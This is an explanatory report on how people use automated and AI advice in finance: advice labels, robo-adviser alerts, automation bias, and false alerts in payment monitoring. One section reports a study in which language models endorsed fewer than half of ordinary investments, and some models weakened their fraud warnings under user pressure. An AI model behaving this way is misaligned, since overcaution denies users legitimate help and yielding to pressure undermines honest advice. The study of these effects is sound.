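For the next stage, the researchers chose ten loans and gave customers the advice that bankers had most often settled on for each. This advice differed from the model's on two loans. The model favoured a €5,000 loan to a care worker at 20% interest, but the bankers advised against it. The model advised against a €30,000 loan to an engineer at 16%, but the bankers favoured it. Both borrowers repaid, so the bankers were wrong about the first loan and right about the second. The model's advice and the bankers' advice were each right about seven of the ten loans.

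### Three labels for the advice

The researchers recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. For each of the ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep. They decided once without advice and once with it, and knew that a lottery would pay some of them the real result of one decision. The researchers randomly assigned each customer one of three descriptions of the adviser.

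| What the customer heard | Where the advice came from | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The model alone | 45 |
| A banker who worked with an AI | Bankers who had seen the model's rating | 42 |
| A banker | The same bankers' advice, with no mention of the AI | 43 |

The model and the bankers had given identical advice on four loans, so only the stated source differed. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when they thought it came from a banker with an AI, and 68% of the time when they thought it came from an AI alone. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect at 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between customers. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it at least as often as those who thought it came from a banker with an AI.

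Yang and colleagues also report that payoffs were 44.92% higher with the banker-and-AI label than with the AI label. This mostly means that customers who heard about a banker were more likely to stay out of two bad loans. The calculation gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so in effect it compares the labels only on the four loans with identical advice. All four recommendations happened to be right. The gain came from the riskier loans, and the two risky loans among the four both defaulted. The percentage is also not a difference in euros. The estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff plus one, and on that scale losing an entire €100 counts almost seven times as much as gaining another €100.

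The advice did less well over all ten loans. Under the study's payoff rule, always following the model would have earned an average of about €107 per loan, compared with €111 for always following the bankers and €112 for investing in every loan. Across the three groups, customers' average payoff fell from €115 before the advice to €111 after it, although their results became less variable. The experiment is good evidence that a banker's involvement makes customers follow advice, but much weaker evidence that it raises their payoffs.

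### Comfort and competence

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to *emotional trust*, a feeling of comfort in relying on an adviser, rather than to a belief that the banker improves the advice. If customers had expected the banker and the AI to complement each other, they should have followed the two together more than the banker alone, but they didn't. The label also mattered more for riskier loans (21 points), where one would expect people to want reassurance, than for safer ones (9 points, which could be chance).

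To test the explanation, the researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 and analysed the answers of 87 people. Everyone got the same advice on the same ten loans and heard that it was right about 70% of the time. Those who thought it came from a banker with an AI followed it 7 percentage points more often than those who thought it came from an AI alone. Among people who were unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement was also associated with more emotional trust, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more. The researchers found no such pattern for belief in the adviser's competence.

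This is plausible, but the evidence allows other explanations. In the branches, the banker-and-AI description also told customers that the banker's commission gave him no reason to mislead them. That could convince a customer who felt no particular warmth towards bankers. The online experiment left this assurance out, and the effect was less than half as large, though the difference might be due to chance. The online participants also answered the questions about trust after making their decisions, so following the advice may have led them to report more trust. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the label's effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9. The questions about competence were also a poor measure, because the answers to them didn't agree well with each other.

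Customers followed the advice more often when a banker's name was attached, although it was no more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that this could hurt customers when the advice is poor. For example, both the model and the bankers recommended a €12,000 loan to a care worker who defaulted. If 1,000 customers received that recommendation and followed it as often as in the four-loan comparison, about 790 would lose their €100 with the banker's name attached, compared with 680 without it. The bankers in the study were paid for being right, but customers may place the same trust in an adviser who earns commission on sales and has less incentive to be accurate.

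### The price of letting the investor decide

A robo-adviser is software that recommends or manages investments. Many trade automatically, but *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studies one that trades only with the investor's approval. A French asset manager introduced it in August 2017 for employees who save through their company. Employees answer questions about their finances and attitude to risk, and the software proposes how to divide their savings among the available funds. If the mix later drifts too far from this target, the software emails the investor, who can log in and accept the trades that would restore the target. If she does nothing, her savings stay as they are.

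To estimate what this freedom costs, Bianchi and Brière compared what each subscriber actually earned with what they would have earned if the software had made every suggested trade immediately. In their main analysis, automatic trading would have added an average of 0.054% a year, although their introduction gives 0.025%. On the average savings of €34,811, even the higher figure comes to about €19 a year.

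Letting investors decide whether to act on the software's email alerts cost them little, even though they rebalanced after only about 44% of them. One reason is that their portfolios rarely strayed far from their targets. The software sent alerts in 8.6% of months, when an investor's share of equities was on average 6.2 percentage points from its target. If equities earn 5 percentage points a year more than the rest of her savings, a shortfall of that size costs her 0.31% a year while it lasts, or less than 0.03% a year if it lasts for 8.6% of the time. Someone who never responds could drift further and lose more.

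The average also combines gains and losses that partly cancel out. With automatic trading, 5% of investors would have earned at least 2.9% a year more, while another 5% would have earned at least 1.3% less. Bianchi and Brière found that investors' personal characteristics explained little of this variation, and the figures don't show whether those who did better without automatic trading had judged well or been lucky.

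Market conditions mattered more. During the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, investors rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. Rebalancing after a fall usually means buying more of what has just lost money, so their reluctance is understandable. Ignoring the alerts cost them money if prices recovered quickly, but would have saved money if prices had kept falling. Returns also don't fully measure the effect of ignoring alerts, because rebalancing is meant to keep risk near the level the investor chose. An investor who ignores alerts while equities rise may earn more but end up with a portfolio that is too risky for her.

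The alerts seem to have raised returns by more than automatic trading would have added. By June 2021, subscribers had earned a cumulative 12.61%, and they would have earned 12.85% with automatic trading. Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with people who had considered the service but declined it, and who already held roughly the mix of funds it recommended. The comparison group earned 7.03%. Subscribers chose the service, so they may have differed in other ways, but the two groups behaved similarly in the months before an alert and differently after it. Brière works for Amundi, and the data came from Amundi's savings accounts.

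Giving subscribers some control may also have attracted more of them, since laboratory experiments suggest that people accept an algorithm more readily when they keep some control. The study couldn't measure this possible benefit. TSE Reflect's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that robo-advisers should educate people, not replace their judgment. But the study didn't test whether anyone learned to invest. When subscribers rebalanced, they followed the software about 85% of the time, which may reflect understanding or just a habit of clicking "accept".

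An alert does nothing for a customer who never reads it. Ben-David and colleagues studied this in an experiment with overdraft warnings, some of which customers ignored. Suppose that reading a warning prevents half of overdrafts, but only one customer in five reads it. The warnings then prevent 10% of overdrafts. To measure this effect, the bank has to compare everyone it sent a warning with a randomly chosen group it sent none. A comparison of readers with non-readers would partly reflect the fact that careful people pay fewer fees anyway. An automatic transfer from savings, if the customer has agreed to it in advance, can prevent the overdraft whether or not she reads the warning.

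### Choosing from a formula's list

The French investors were choosing among funds, so even those who ignored the software usually held something close to what it recommended. A customer who picks individual stocks can stray much further from the advice. The American fund manager Joel Greenblatt let clients either follow his stock-picking formula automatically or make their own choices from its list of stocks. He reported that over two years between 2009 and 2011, the automatic accounts gained 84.1% and the self-managed ones 59.4%.

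The clients chose their own group, so the difference of about 9 percentage points a year may have causes other than overriding the formula. Those who wanted to pick stocks may have been more nervous, opened their accounts at different times or invested their money more gradually. Uninvested cash alone could account for the whole gap. A client who put 71% of her money into exactly the stocks the formula would have bought, and left the rest in cash without interest, would also have gained about 59.4%.

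Whether an investor's cash counts as an override depends on why she held it. If she was too frightened to buy, her control over the account cost her money. If she needed the cash for a house, the automatic account would have been wrong for her, whatever it earned. Greenblatt's totals don't show why investors held cash.

Greenblatt's firm could have learned more by using the French method and calculating, for each self-managed account, what the same deposits on the same dates would have earned under the formula. This would have separated the effect of stock choice from the effect of deposit timing. To find out how control affects people who wouldn't have asked for it, the firm would have had to randomly assign willing clients to the two kinds of account.

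### Warning a customer about fraud

In the cases so far, customers who were free to override advice mostly risked lower returns. A customer who wants to invest in a fraud may lose everything, and a clear warning may be the most useful thing an adviser can give her. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared the warnings that people and language models give.

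Twelve scenarios described possible investments. Three were ordinary, such as an S&P 500 index fund, and three were risky but legitimate. The other six had strong signs of fraud. One fund claimed to earn 40% every year with almost no ups and downs. A subtler one reported returns of 12% a year for nine years, through two market crises. Its strategy was secret, and nobody could check its auditor's credentials.

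Seven language models answered a simulated investor in 3,360 conversations, and 1,201 American adults, playing a knowledgeable adviser, answered one scenario each. Half of the investors asked for an honest assessment, while the others were already enthusiastic. If the adviser warned the investor, the investor pushed back, for example by claiming to have done the research or mentioning other people who had invested.

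| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed an ordinary investment | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Endorsed a risky but legitimate one | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Endorsed a fraudulent one | 13–14% | 0% |
| Dropped a fraud warning under pressure | 16–26% | 0–8% |

The investor's enthusiasm made little difference to either group's first answer. The models did better on fraud but were too cautious about ordinary investments, endorsing fewer than half of them when endorsement was the right answer. The models also responded differently to pressure. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points on a five-point scale, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's became slightly stronger. When Powdthavee instructed models to keep the user satisfied, they still warned about every fraud, but less strongly.

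The figures for dropped warnings aren't fully comparable between people and language models, because people reported whether they were still warning the investor, while GPT-4o judged the models' text. When GPT-4o also judged what people had written to enthusiastic investors, it found that only 4–12% had dropped their warning. About 29% of the people who reached that stage wrote nothing usable, and most of them said they were still warning the investor. So some of what looks like giving in to pressure was probably a loss of interest in the survey. GPT-4o was also one of the seven models tested, although a second model agreed with its judgments about whether a warning was present.

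The survey also recorded stated choices about an imaginary investor's money, made by members of the public, most of them financially literate, rather than professionals. A licensed adviser can check whether a fund is registered, ask for its accounts and take a day to think, and she may lose her job if she recommends a fraud. Powdthavee leaves the comparison with licensed advisers open. His results apply more directly to someone choosing between a chatbot and a well-informed friend, though the friend might try harder if the money were real.

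The experiment also ends before the investor decides what to do. The German customers in 2021 followed identical advice less often when they thought it came from an AI. If investors treat fraud warnings the same way, a human adviser who misses more frauds than an AI might still talk more people out of the ones she notices. People may have become more willing to listen to AI since then. A bank could find out by randomly attributing the same warning to an adviser or an AI and recording who still asks to transfer the money.

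## Why do people accept wrong signals and reject right ones?

People who work with automated systems sometimes follow wrong signals and sometimes overrule right ones. Most of the research on these mistakes comes from cockpits, control rooms, hospitals and hiring. It suggests that both depend largely on how much of the work the system has taken over and how often the person sees it fail.

### Four stages of a decision

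*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A system can automate each stage to a different degree. At the third stage, for example, it may list the options, recommend one, or decide alone.

| Output | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
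|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Software | Software | Loan officer | Loan officer |
| Trade recommendation | Software | Software | Software proposes, manager decides | Trader |
| Automatic order | Software | Software | Software | Software, unless a trader stops it |

A loan officer who sees only a score has to form her own opinion about the loan. Once the bank adds a cut-off, the system recommends a decision, and she can accept it without forming an opinion. Researchers would call this a higher *degree of automation*, meaning that the system has taken over a later stage of the decision or does more within a stage.

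### Why people stop checking

Suppose a manager approves trades that software proposes while she also answers client emails. The software has been right for months, so the next email probably deserves her attention more than another check does. Psychologists call the resulting lack of monitoring *complacency*. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links it to situations in which other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

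Automation bias covers both wrong signals and missing ones, but in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. They let people get used to an aid that worked, then looked at what happened the first time it failed. The difference matters to a bank because a wrong recommendation at least puts the case in front of someone, whereas staff have nothing on the screen to check when the software doesn't flag a suspicious payment.

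Experience doesn't protect people from these errors. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. It also describes a study in which radiologists missed cancers because of flawed software recommendations.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. If one in 1,000 recommendations is wrong, a reviewer who reads 60 a day will see an error about once every 17 working days. Her employer may ask her to record each check, but Bainbridge warns that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

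### Harder cases and less practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers of industrial plants automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of others. The operator also has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Something unusual has probably happened by then, so he needs more skill than average, but he has had less practice than when he ran the plant by hand.

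This affects knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations of operators would not have.

Something similar could happen in lending. The lender in Zhejiang could presumably hire experienced officers only because other institutions had kept giving them practice. If every lender automated at once, none could hire such people. This doesn't prove that anyone's skills declined, but a bank could test for a decline by having its officers assess a sample of old files without the scores each year and tracking their accuracy.

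Automation may erode less skill in finance than in an industrial plant. An operator who turns a valve soon sees what happens, while an officer who approves a loan may wait two years to see how it turns out. If she learned little from deciding by hand, the bank loses little when she stops. But she can find out within a day whether two late payments belong to another customer, so her ability to notice such errors could improve with practice and fade without it.

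Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking an operator to check the decisions of a system that was installed because it decides better than he does. He can't repeat its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. This is a serious problem for an officer who has to judge how a scorecard weighed 70 facts, but less so for one who has to check whether the facts are true.

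Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. A control system may compensate for a developing fault until the fault is too large to control. A lending model that charges riskier borrowers more could similarly keep profits steady for a while as the quality of its borrowers falls.

*Ironies of Automation* is more than forty years old, and technology has become much more reliable. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* uses published cases to argue that the problems Bainbridge described persist, but acknowledges that such cases can't show how common those problems are. Greater reliability alone would not refute Bainbridge, because she argues that operators get the least practice with the systems that fail least.

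### What happens when the system fails

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects people's work in routine operation and when the automation fails. In Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it leaves people less aware of what is going on and worse at recovering from failures.

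The trade-off may still favour automation, depending on how often the system fails. Suppose a bank switches from giving its officers a score to giving them a full recommendation. When the system works properly, wrong decisions fall from 2% to 1%. When it fails, they rise from 30% to 60%, because the officers have stopped looking closely. The bank makes fewer mistakes overall as long as the system fails in less than about 3% of cases. If a mistake during a failure costs ten times as much as a routine one, the limit drops to about one case in 300. The average failure rate over a good year could understate the risk, since failures may cluster in a recession.

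Some researchers doubt that the trade-off is reliable enough to guide design. Kaber, an engineer, was concerned that individual experiments on levels of automation show inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from the interaction of their parts, so researchers should draw principles from studies of real complex settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that simplified and more elaborate versions of it can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

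The criticism probably matters more for trading than for lending. A loan officer who reviews one application at a time is doing something fairly close to a laboratory task. Jamieson and Skraaning have in mind a setting more like that of a trader who supervises several programs that react to each other and to other firms' programs.

### Is a better AI a worse partner?

People may also check less because checking is no longer worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who gets an AI's signal about a job candidate. She can rely on the signal or make an effort to learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and making the effort subtracts C. She makes it only if, after seeing the signal, she thinks the probability that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, her chance of being wrong without checking is less than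 C, so checking isn't worth the effort.

The signal s lies between 0 and 1. Its probability density is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) for bad ones, where a is the AI's precision. If half of all candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one is good as

s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)).

If C = 0.1 and a = 3, the probability falls below 10% when s is below 1/4, so she rejects those candidates without checking. A good candidate gets a signal that low with probability (1/4)³, or 1.6%. Bad candidates get misleadingly high signals equally often, so 1.6% of all her decisions are wrong. The same calculation for other values of a gives this table.

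| Precision (a) | AI alone is right | Candidates she checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 2% | 0.2% |

So a better AI can lead to worse decisions, until it is so good that the skipped checks hardly matter. The recruiter is still behaving reasonably, because when a rises from 2 to 3, she loses 0.6 points of accuracy but saves effort worth about 4 points. Her employer is worse off only if it cares about accuracy and not about her time.

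In the model, Dell'Acqua also assumes that checking always reveals the truth. Algorithm aversion can therefore only improve decisions, because a recruiter who underestimates the AI checks more often. He acknowledges that this assumption rules out cases where an overconfident person replaces a good signal with a worse judgment. Those cases are important in his experiment.

He hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform to screen 44 applications each for a software job, considering only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested people's skills, so he knew which candidates were good enough. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a "bad" AI that was right 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right 85% of the time, or a perfect one. He told recruiters in their instructions how accurate their AI was. They earned their usual hourly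 rate and up to $20 more for accuracy.

Each recruiter judged four applications without AI and eight more with whatever help they were assigned, and learned after each one whether they were right. The results come from the other 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The score in the table also depends on how confident recruiters were in each decision.

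| Help | Decisions that were right | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Bad AI (75% right) | 75% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Good AI (85% right) | 74% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with the bad one, but the strength of the evidence depends on the measure. The difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06), while the difference in the share of right decisions could easily be chance (p of about 0.5). It is safer to conclude that an AI that was right ten percentage points more often did not measurably improve the recruiters' decisions.

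"Falling asleep" can't be the whole explanation. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the good AI would have been right 85% of the time. The group with the good AI spent less time on each application than the group with the bad AI, but still followed the AI only about 74% of the time. Their accuracy implies that, in every 100 cases, they corrected about 8 of the AI's mistakes and overrode about 18 correct recommendations. The group with the perfect AI wrongly overrode it in about 15% of cases, although the instructions gave its accuracy as more than 99%.

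So the experiment shows people checking too little and overriding too much at the same time. (The figure for the bad AI is puzzling. Recruiters reportedly followed it only 53% of the time, which would mean that they caught nearly all of its mistakes while also overturning almost a third of its correct recommendations.)

Dell'Acqua attributes much of the pattern to experienced recruiters, who were more likely to think for themselves. The bad AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points for experienced recruiters and 0.4 points for less experienced ones, while the perfect AI raised it by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 points for less experienced ones. These differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

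He suggests that firms may want an AI designed to keep people engaged, even at some cost in accuracy. But in this task, the firm would have done better to let the good AI decide alone. A worse AI makes sense only if people's attention makes up for its lower accuracy, and recruiters using the bad AI were only as accurate as the AI alone. This was also a one-hour hiring task for freelancers. A loan officer who can phone the borrower might gain more from extra time than the recruiters did from their extra ten seconds.

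### Why people overrule good advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, even when they had also seen it do better than a person. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite tendency. In the experiments, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person.

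The two findings are compatible because the conditions were different. People who are simply given an algorithm's estimate haven't seen it fail. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its judgment and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting. A fund manager is therefore likely to be averse to a model if she has watched it lose money, considers herself an expert and must choose between its estimate and her own. A junior employee who gets a score from a new system may well accept it too readily.

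In-Mind also suggests that people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, so just approving the AI's answer feels wrong to them. They underestimate the AI even when they see statistics on its accuracy, and they dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. These reasons are In-Mind's interpretation of the research, and they are hard to separate in practice. For example, Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. They may have distrusted the system, or been bored and wanted to use their skills.

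Recent studies help separate some of these motives. The German savings-bank customers' reaction to the AI label looks like a preference for people, while overconfidence was the main problem in Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checking experiments. An employer may be able to persuade staff who distrust a model by showing them evidence of its accuracy, but staff who overrate their own judgment may need to see their own mistakes. Some recruiters overruled an AI they knew to be nearly perfect, which suggests that the model's record alone won't be enough for overconfident staff.

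Current language models could lead people to reject right signals or accept wrong ones. A careful reader who catches an invented figure has seen the system err, which could produce the reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues described. A hurried reader who misses it may fall into the fluency trap and trust the answer too much.

### How far the findings carry over to finance

Limits on attention should affect bank staff much as they affect pilots, because they don't depend on what people know about how good the system is. But a loan officer has more time than a pilot and can put a difficult file aside until the next day. Findings from flight simulators therefore apply better to a trader with seconds to act than to someone reviewing a mortgage.

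Findings about how people learn to trust a system are harder to apply to finance, where luck can make even a long series of outcomes misleading. Dell'Acqua's recruiters found out immediately whether they had been right in each practice case, and radiologists may get a biopsy result.

Suppose a model gets the direction of a stock right 53% of the time, and a manager with no skill gets it right 50% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, she has about a one-in-three chance of making more correct calls than the model over 100 forecasts. If she does, she will seem to have good evidence for overruling it. In lending, the signal is stronger. Over 100 loans, an officer who is right 80% of the time has only about a one-in-50 chance of beating a model that is right 90% of the time. But the officer has to wait for those results, and some will be missing because of selective labels.

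Missing results also bias a loan officer's view of the model. She finds out when it approves a borrower who defaults, but not when it correctly rejects someone who would have defaulted. If she judges the model from memory, she will therefore tend to judge it by its failures, and seeing such failures is what produced aversion in the laboratory.

This suggests the more common mistake differs between jobs. A manager who uses a weak stock forecast often sees it fail, so aversion is more likely. A supervisor of software that processes thousands of payments without a visible error has no reason to check it, so complacency is more likely. Researchers could test this by comparing how often people in each job reject correct recommendations and accept wrong ones. Sports betting, where outcomes are also noisy, offers some support for the prediction about aversion. In-Mind cites experiments in which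 bettors did worse than they could have done by following simulated AI advice.

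## What happens when most alerts are false?

Banks process too many payments for people to read them all, so software flags the ones that look like fraud or money laundering, and analysts review those. Because crime is rare among payments, even very accurate software mostly flags innocent customers. An analyst who dismisses nearly every alert may therefore be doing her job well, but she could produce almost the same record by dismissing every alert unread.

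### One million payments

Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's one million payments are illicit, and that its software flags 90% of the illicit payments and 2% of the legitimate ones. It produces 900 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones, so 4.3% of the alerts are correct. Reviewing all 20,880 at five minutes each takes analysts 1,740 hours, about a year's work for one person.

The software classifies 98% of all payments correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. Precision also depends on how common illicit payments are. If only 100 of the million payments were illicit, the same software's precision would be below 0.5%.

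The bank can reduce the work by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more crime. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the scores of legitimate and illicit payments both follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Legitimate payments flagged | Illicit payments caught | Illicit payments missed | Alerts | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 955 | 45 | 50,905 | 1.9% | 4,242 |
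| 2% | 900 | 100 | 20,880 | 4.3% | 1,740 |
| 1% | 844 | 156 | 10,834 | 7.8% | 903 |
| 0.5% | 776 | 224 | 5,771 | 13.4% | 481 |
| 0.1% | 597 | 403 | 1,596 | 37.4% | 133 |

Each additional illicit payment takes more work to find than the last. When the bank goes from flagging 0.1% of legitimate payments to 0.5%, it reviews about 23 more alerts for each additional illicit payment it finds. When it goes from 2% to 5%, it reviews around 550 more for each one, or about 45 hours' work. The average precision of 1.9% in the top row doesn't show this increase.

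### Sensitivity and the threshold

The table applies signal detection theory, which describes how well a person or a machine distinguishes real events ("signals") from everything else ("noise"). *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of signals and noise, measured in standard deviations. It is about 3.3 in every row because only the threshold changes. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) write in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that one advantage of signal detection theory is that it measures accuracy separately from bias (the tendency to say "yes" or "no"). If a vendor promises a bank half as many false alerts, the bank should ask whether the new software has a higher d′ or just a higher threshold.

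The best threshold depends on costs and on how common crime is. Let P be the share of payments that are illicit, C_F the cost of a false alert and C_M the cost of a miss. The bank should flag a payment if its score is more likely to come from an illicit payment than from a legitimate one by a factor of at least

((1 − P) / P) × (C_F / C_M).

If a false alert costs $5 of an analyst's time and a miss costs $1,380, the factor is 999 × 5/1,380, or about 3.6, which corresponds to the 2% row. If a miss costs $5,000, the factor falls to about 1, and the bank should flag 4.8% of legitimate payments to catch 95% of illicit ones. If illicit payments were ten times rarer and a miss still cost $1,380, the factor would be 36, and the bank should flag only 0.3% of legitimate payments and catch 72% of illicit ones. The bank would miss more than a quarter of illicit payments, but catching more of them would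 cost more in extra reviews than it would save.

A bank can estimate these numbers more easily for fraud than for money laundering. Fraud victims usually complain, so the bank finds out about many of the cases it missed. Nobody complains about a successful laundering scheme, and a bank that reports a suspicious payment to the authorities may never hear whether it was criminal. The bank can count how many alerts its analysts escalated, but that measures how often the analysts agreed with the software, not how often the software was right.

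Checking unflagged payments at random for missed crimes would take too long, because only about one in 9,800 in the example is illicit. The bank would do better to sample payments just below the threshold. About one in 550 of the payments that it would flag at the 5% setting but not at 2% is illicit, so analysts who read 5,000 of them would find about nine. This would take more than 400 hours, and the bank would still learn nothing about crimes that get very low scores.

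### Tuning the software and the analysts together

In the example so far, analysts read every alert and always reach the right answer. In practice, the threshold also affects how well they work. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an alarm and the person who responds to it as a single detection system. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold isn't the best one for the alarm and the person together, and that designers could improve their combined performance a lot by accounting for the person's workload.

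Suppose the bank's analysts have 900 hours, enough to review 10,800 alerts. At the 2% setting, they can review only about half of the 20,880 alerts. If they work in order of arrival, they will see about 465 of the 900 illicit payments among them. At the 1% setting, the higher threshold reduces the number of illicit payments flagged to 844, but the analysts can review nearly every alert and will see almost all of these payments, nearly twice as many as at the 2% setting.

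The bank could get the same result without moving the threshold if analysts read the highest scores first. Analysts could also review all 20,880 alerts by spending about two and a half minutes on each, but this would be better than the 1% setting only if the hurry made them miss fewer than about 6% of the illicit payments.

A careful second review helps a great deal even if the analyst makes mistakes. If she recognises 90% of the illicit payments among the 20,880 alerts and wrongly escalates 5% of the innocent ones, she passes on 810 illicit payments and 999 legitimate ones. Precision rises from 4.3% to 45%. But this assumes her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Sorkin and Woods treated the two as partially correlated, and an analyst who sees only the data that the software scored will tend to find the same innocent payments suspicious. She can add more by phoning the customer, which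 gives her information the software didn't have.

### Compliance and reliance

An alert system gives its user information even when it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer uses the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who acts because the warning appears shows what Meyer calls *compliance*, and one who takes no action because it hasn't appeared shows *reliance*. In a bank, an analyst complies by investigating a flagged payment, and the bank relies on the software by letting unflagged payments through.

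False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. The "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that is usually false, is a loss of compliance. But people don't adjust fully. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment resembling the control of a production process, in which students partly learned how much to trust a warning but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end.

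False alarms may reduce reliance as well as compliance. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people did a tracking task while an aid monitored something else for them. The aid was right 60% of the time, but for some people all its errors were false alarms, and for others they were all misses. Misses reduced reliance, as expected, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People who got false alarms also did worse at the tracking task than people with no aid.

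Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found nearly the opposite. Student pilots had to keep a cursor on target while watching for other aircraft. In one experiment the alert made as many false alarms as misses, and in a second it made four times as many. The pilots complied less with the second alert but were more accurate and kept the cursor on target better. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a higher rate of false alarms can be justified because misses can have serious consequences. However, more than half of the aircraft in their experiments were on a conflicting course, so even the second alert had a precision of 72%, and the result is little evidence of how people would respond to an alert with a precision of 4%.

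Being able to check an alarm seems to matter more than the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Schuler reports four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When people had no way to check, they ignored many of the low-precision alarms. They ignored far fewer when they could look at further information, even if checking took some effort. But when the researchers gave them more tasks to do at the same time, they began ignoring alarms again. Bank analysts can look things up, so by this account a heavy workload is more likely to make them ignore alerts than low precision alone.

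Schuler also pooled 22 studies of people doing two tasks at once. Each 10-point increase in precision was associated with a 7-point rise in the share of alarms that people followed without checking and a 5-point fall in the share they checked. Above a precision of about 70%, people followed alarms without checking more often than they checked them. Only three of the studies had data on checking, so the 70% figure is a rough estimate.

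Misses damage reliance less in a bank than in a cockpit. In one experiment that Schuler describes, reliance fell by about a quarter when silence was correct 93% of the time instead of 98%. In the payments example, the software's silence is correct 99.99% of the time, and nobody sees most of the misses. They will therefore hardly reduce the bank's reliance on its software, even if they let through a great deal of money.

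### Can an aid be worse than none?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies that compared people who had a diagnostic aid with people who worked alone. As Schuler summarises it, the aid helped on balance if it was right more than about 70% of the time, and did harm below that. The aid's reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so the 70% threshold is an average across quite different tasks.

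Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid that drops below this level, even where they would do better to ignore it. With better aids, the usual problem is that people rely on them too little. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved detection, but people used them less efficiently than the worst one.

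The 70% rule is of little use for monitoring payments. It refers to the share of all cases in which the aid is right, and the bank's software is right in 98% of cases even though 19 out of 20 of its alerts are false. The bank also could not go back to people working alone, because reading a million payments at five minutes each would take more than 83,000 hours. It would be more practical for the bank to ask whether an extra rule or a lower threshold makes the analysts' results worse than they already are.

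### What happens to drug alerts

Banks rarely publish what happens to their alerts, so hospitals offer better evidence. Doctors who prescribe by computer get warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions, which they can usually override. Researchers can then use the patient's records to judge whether the override was appropriate.

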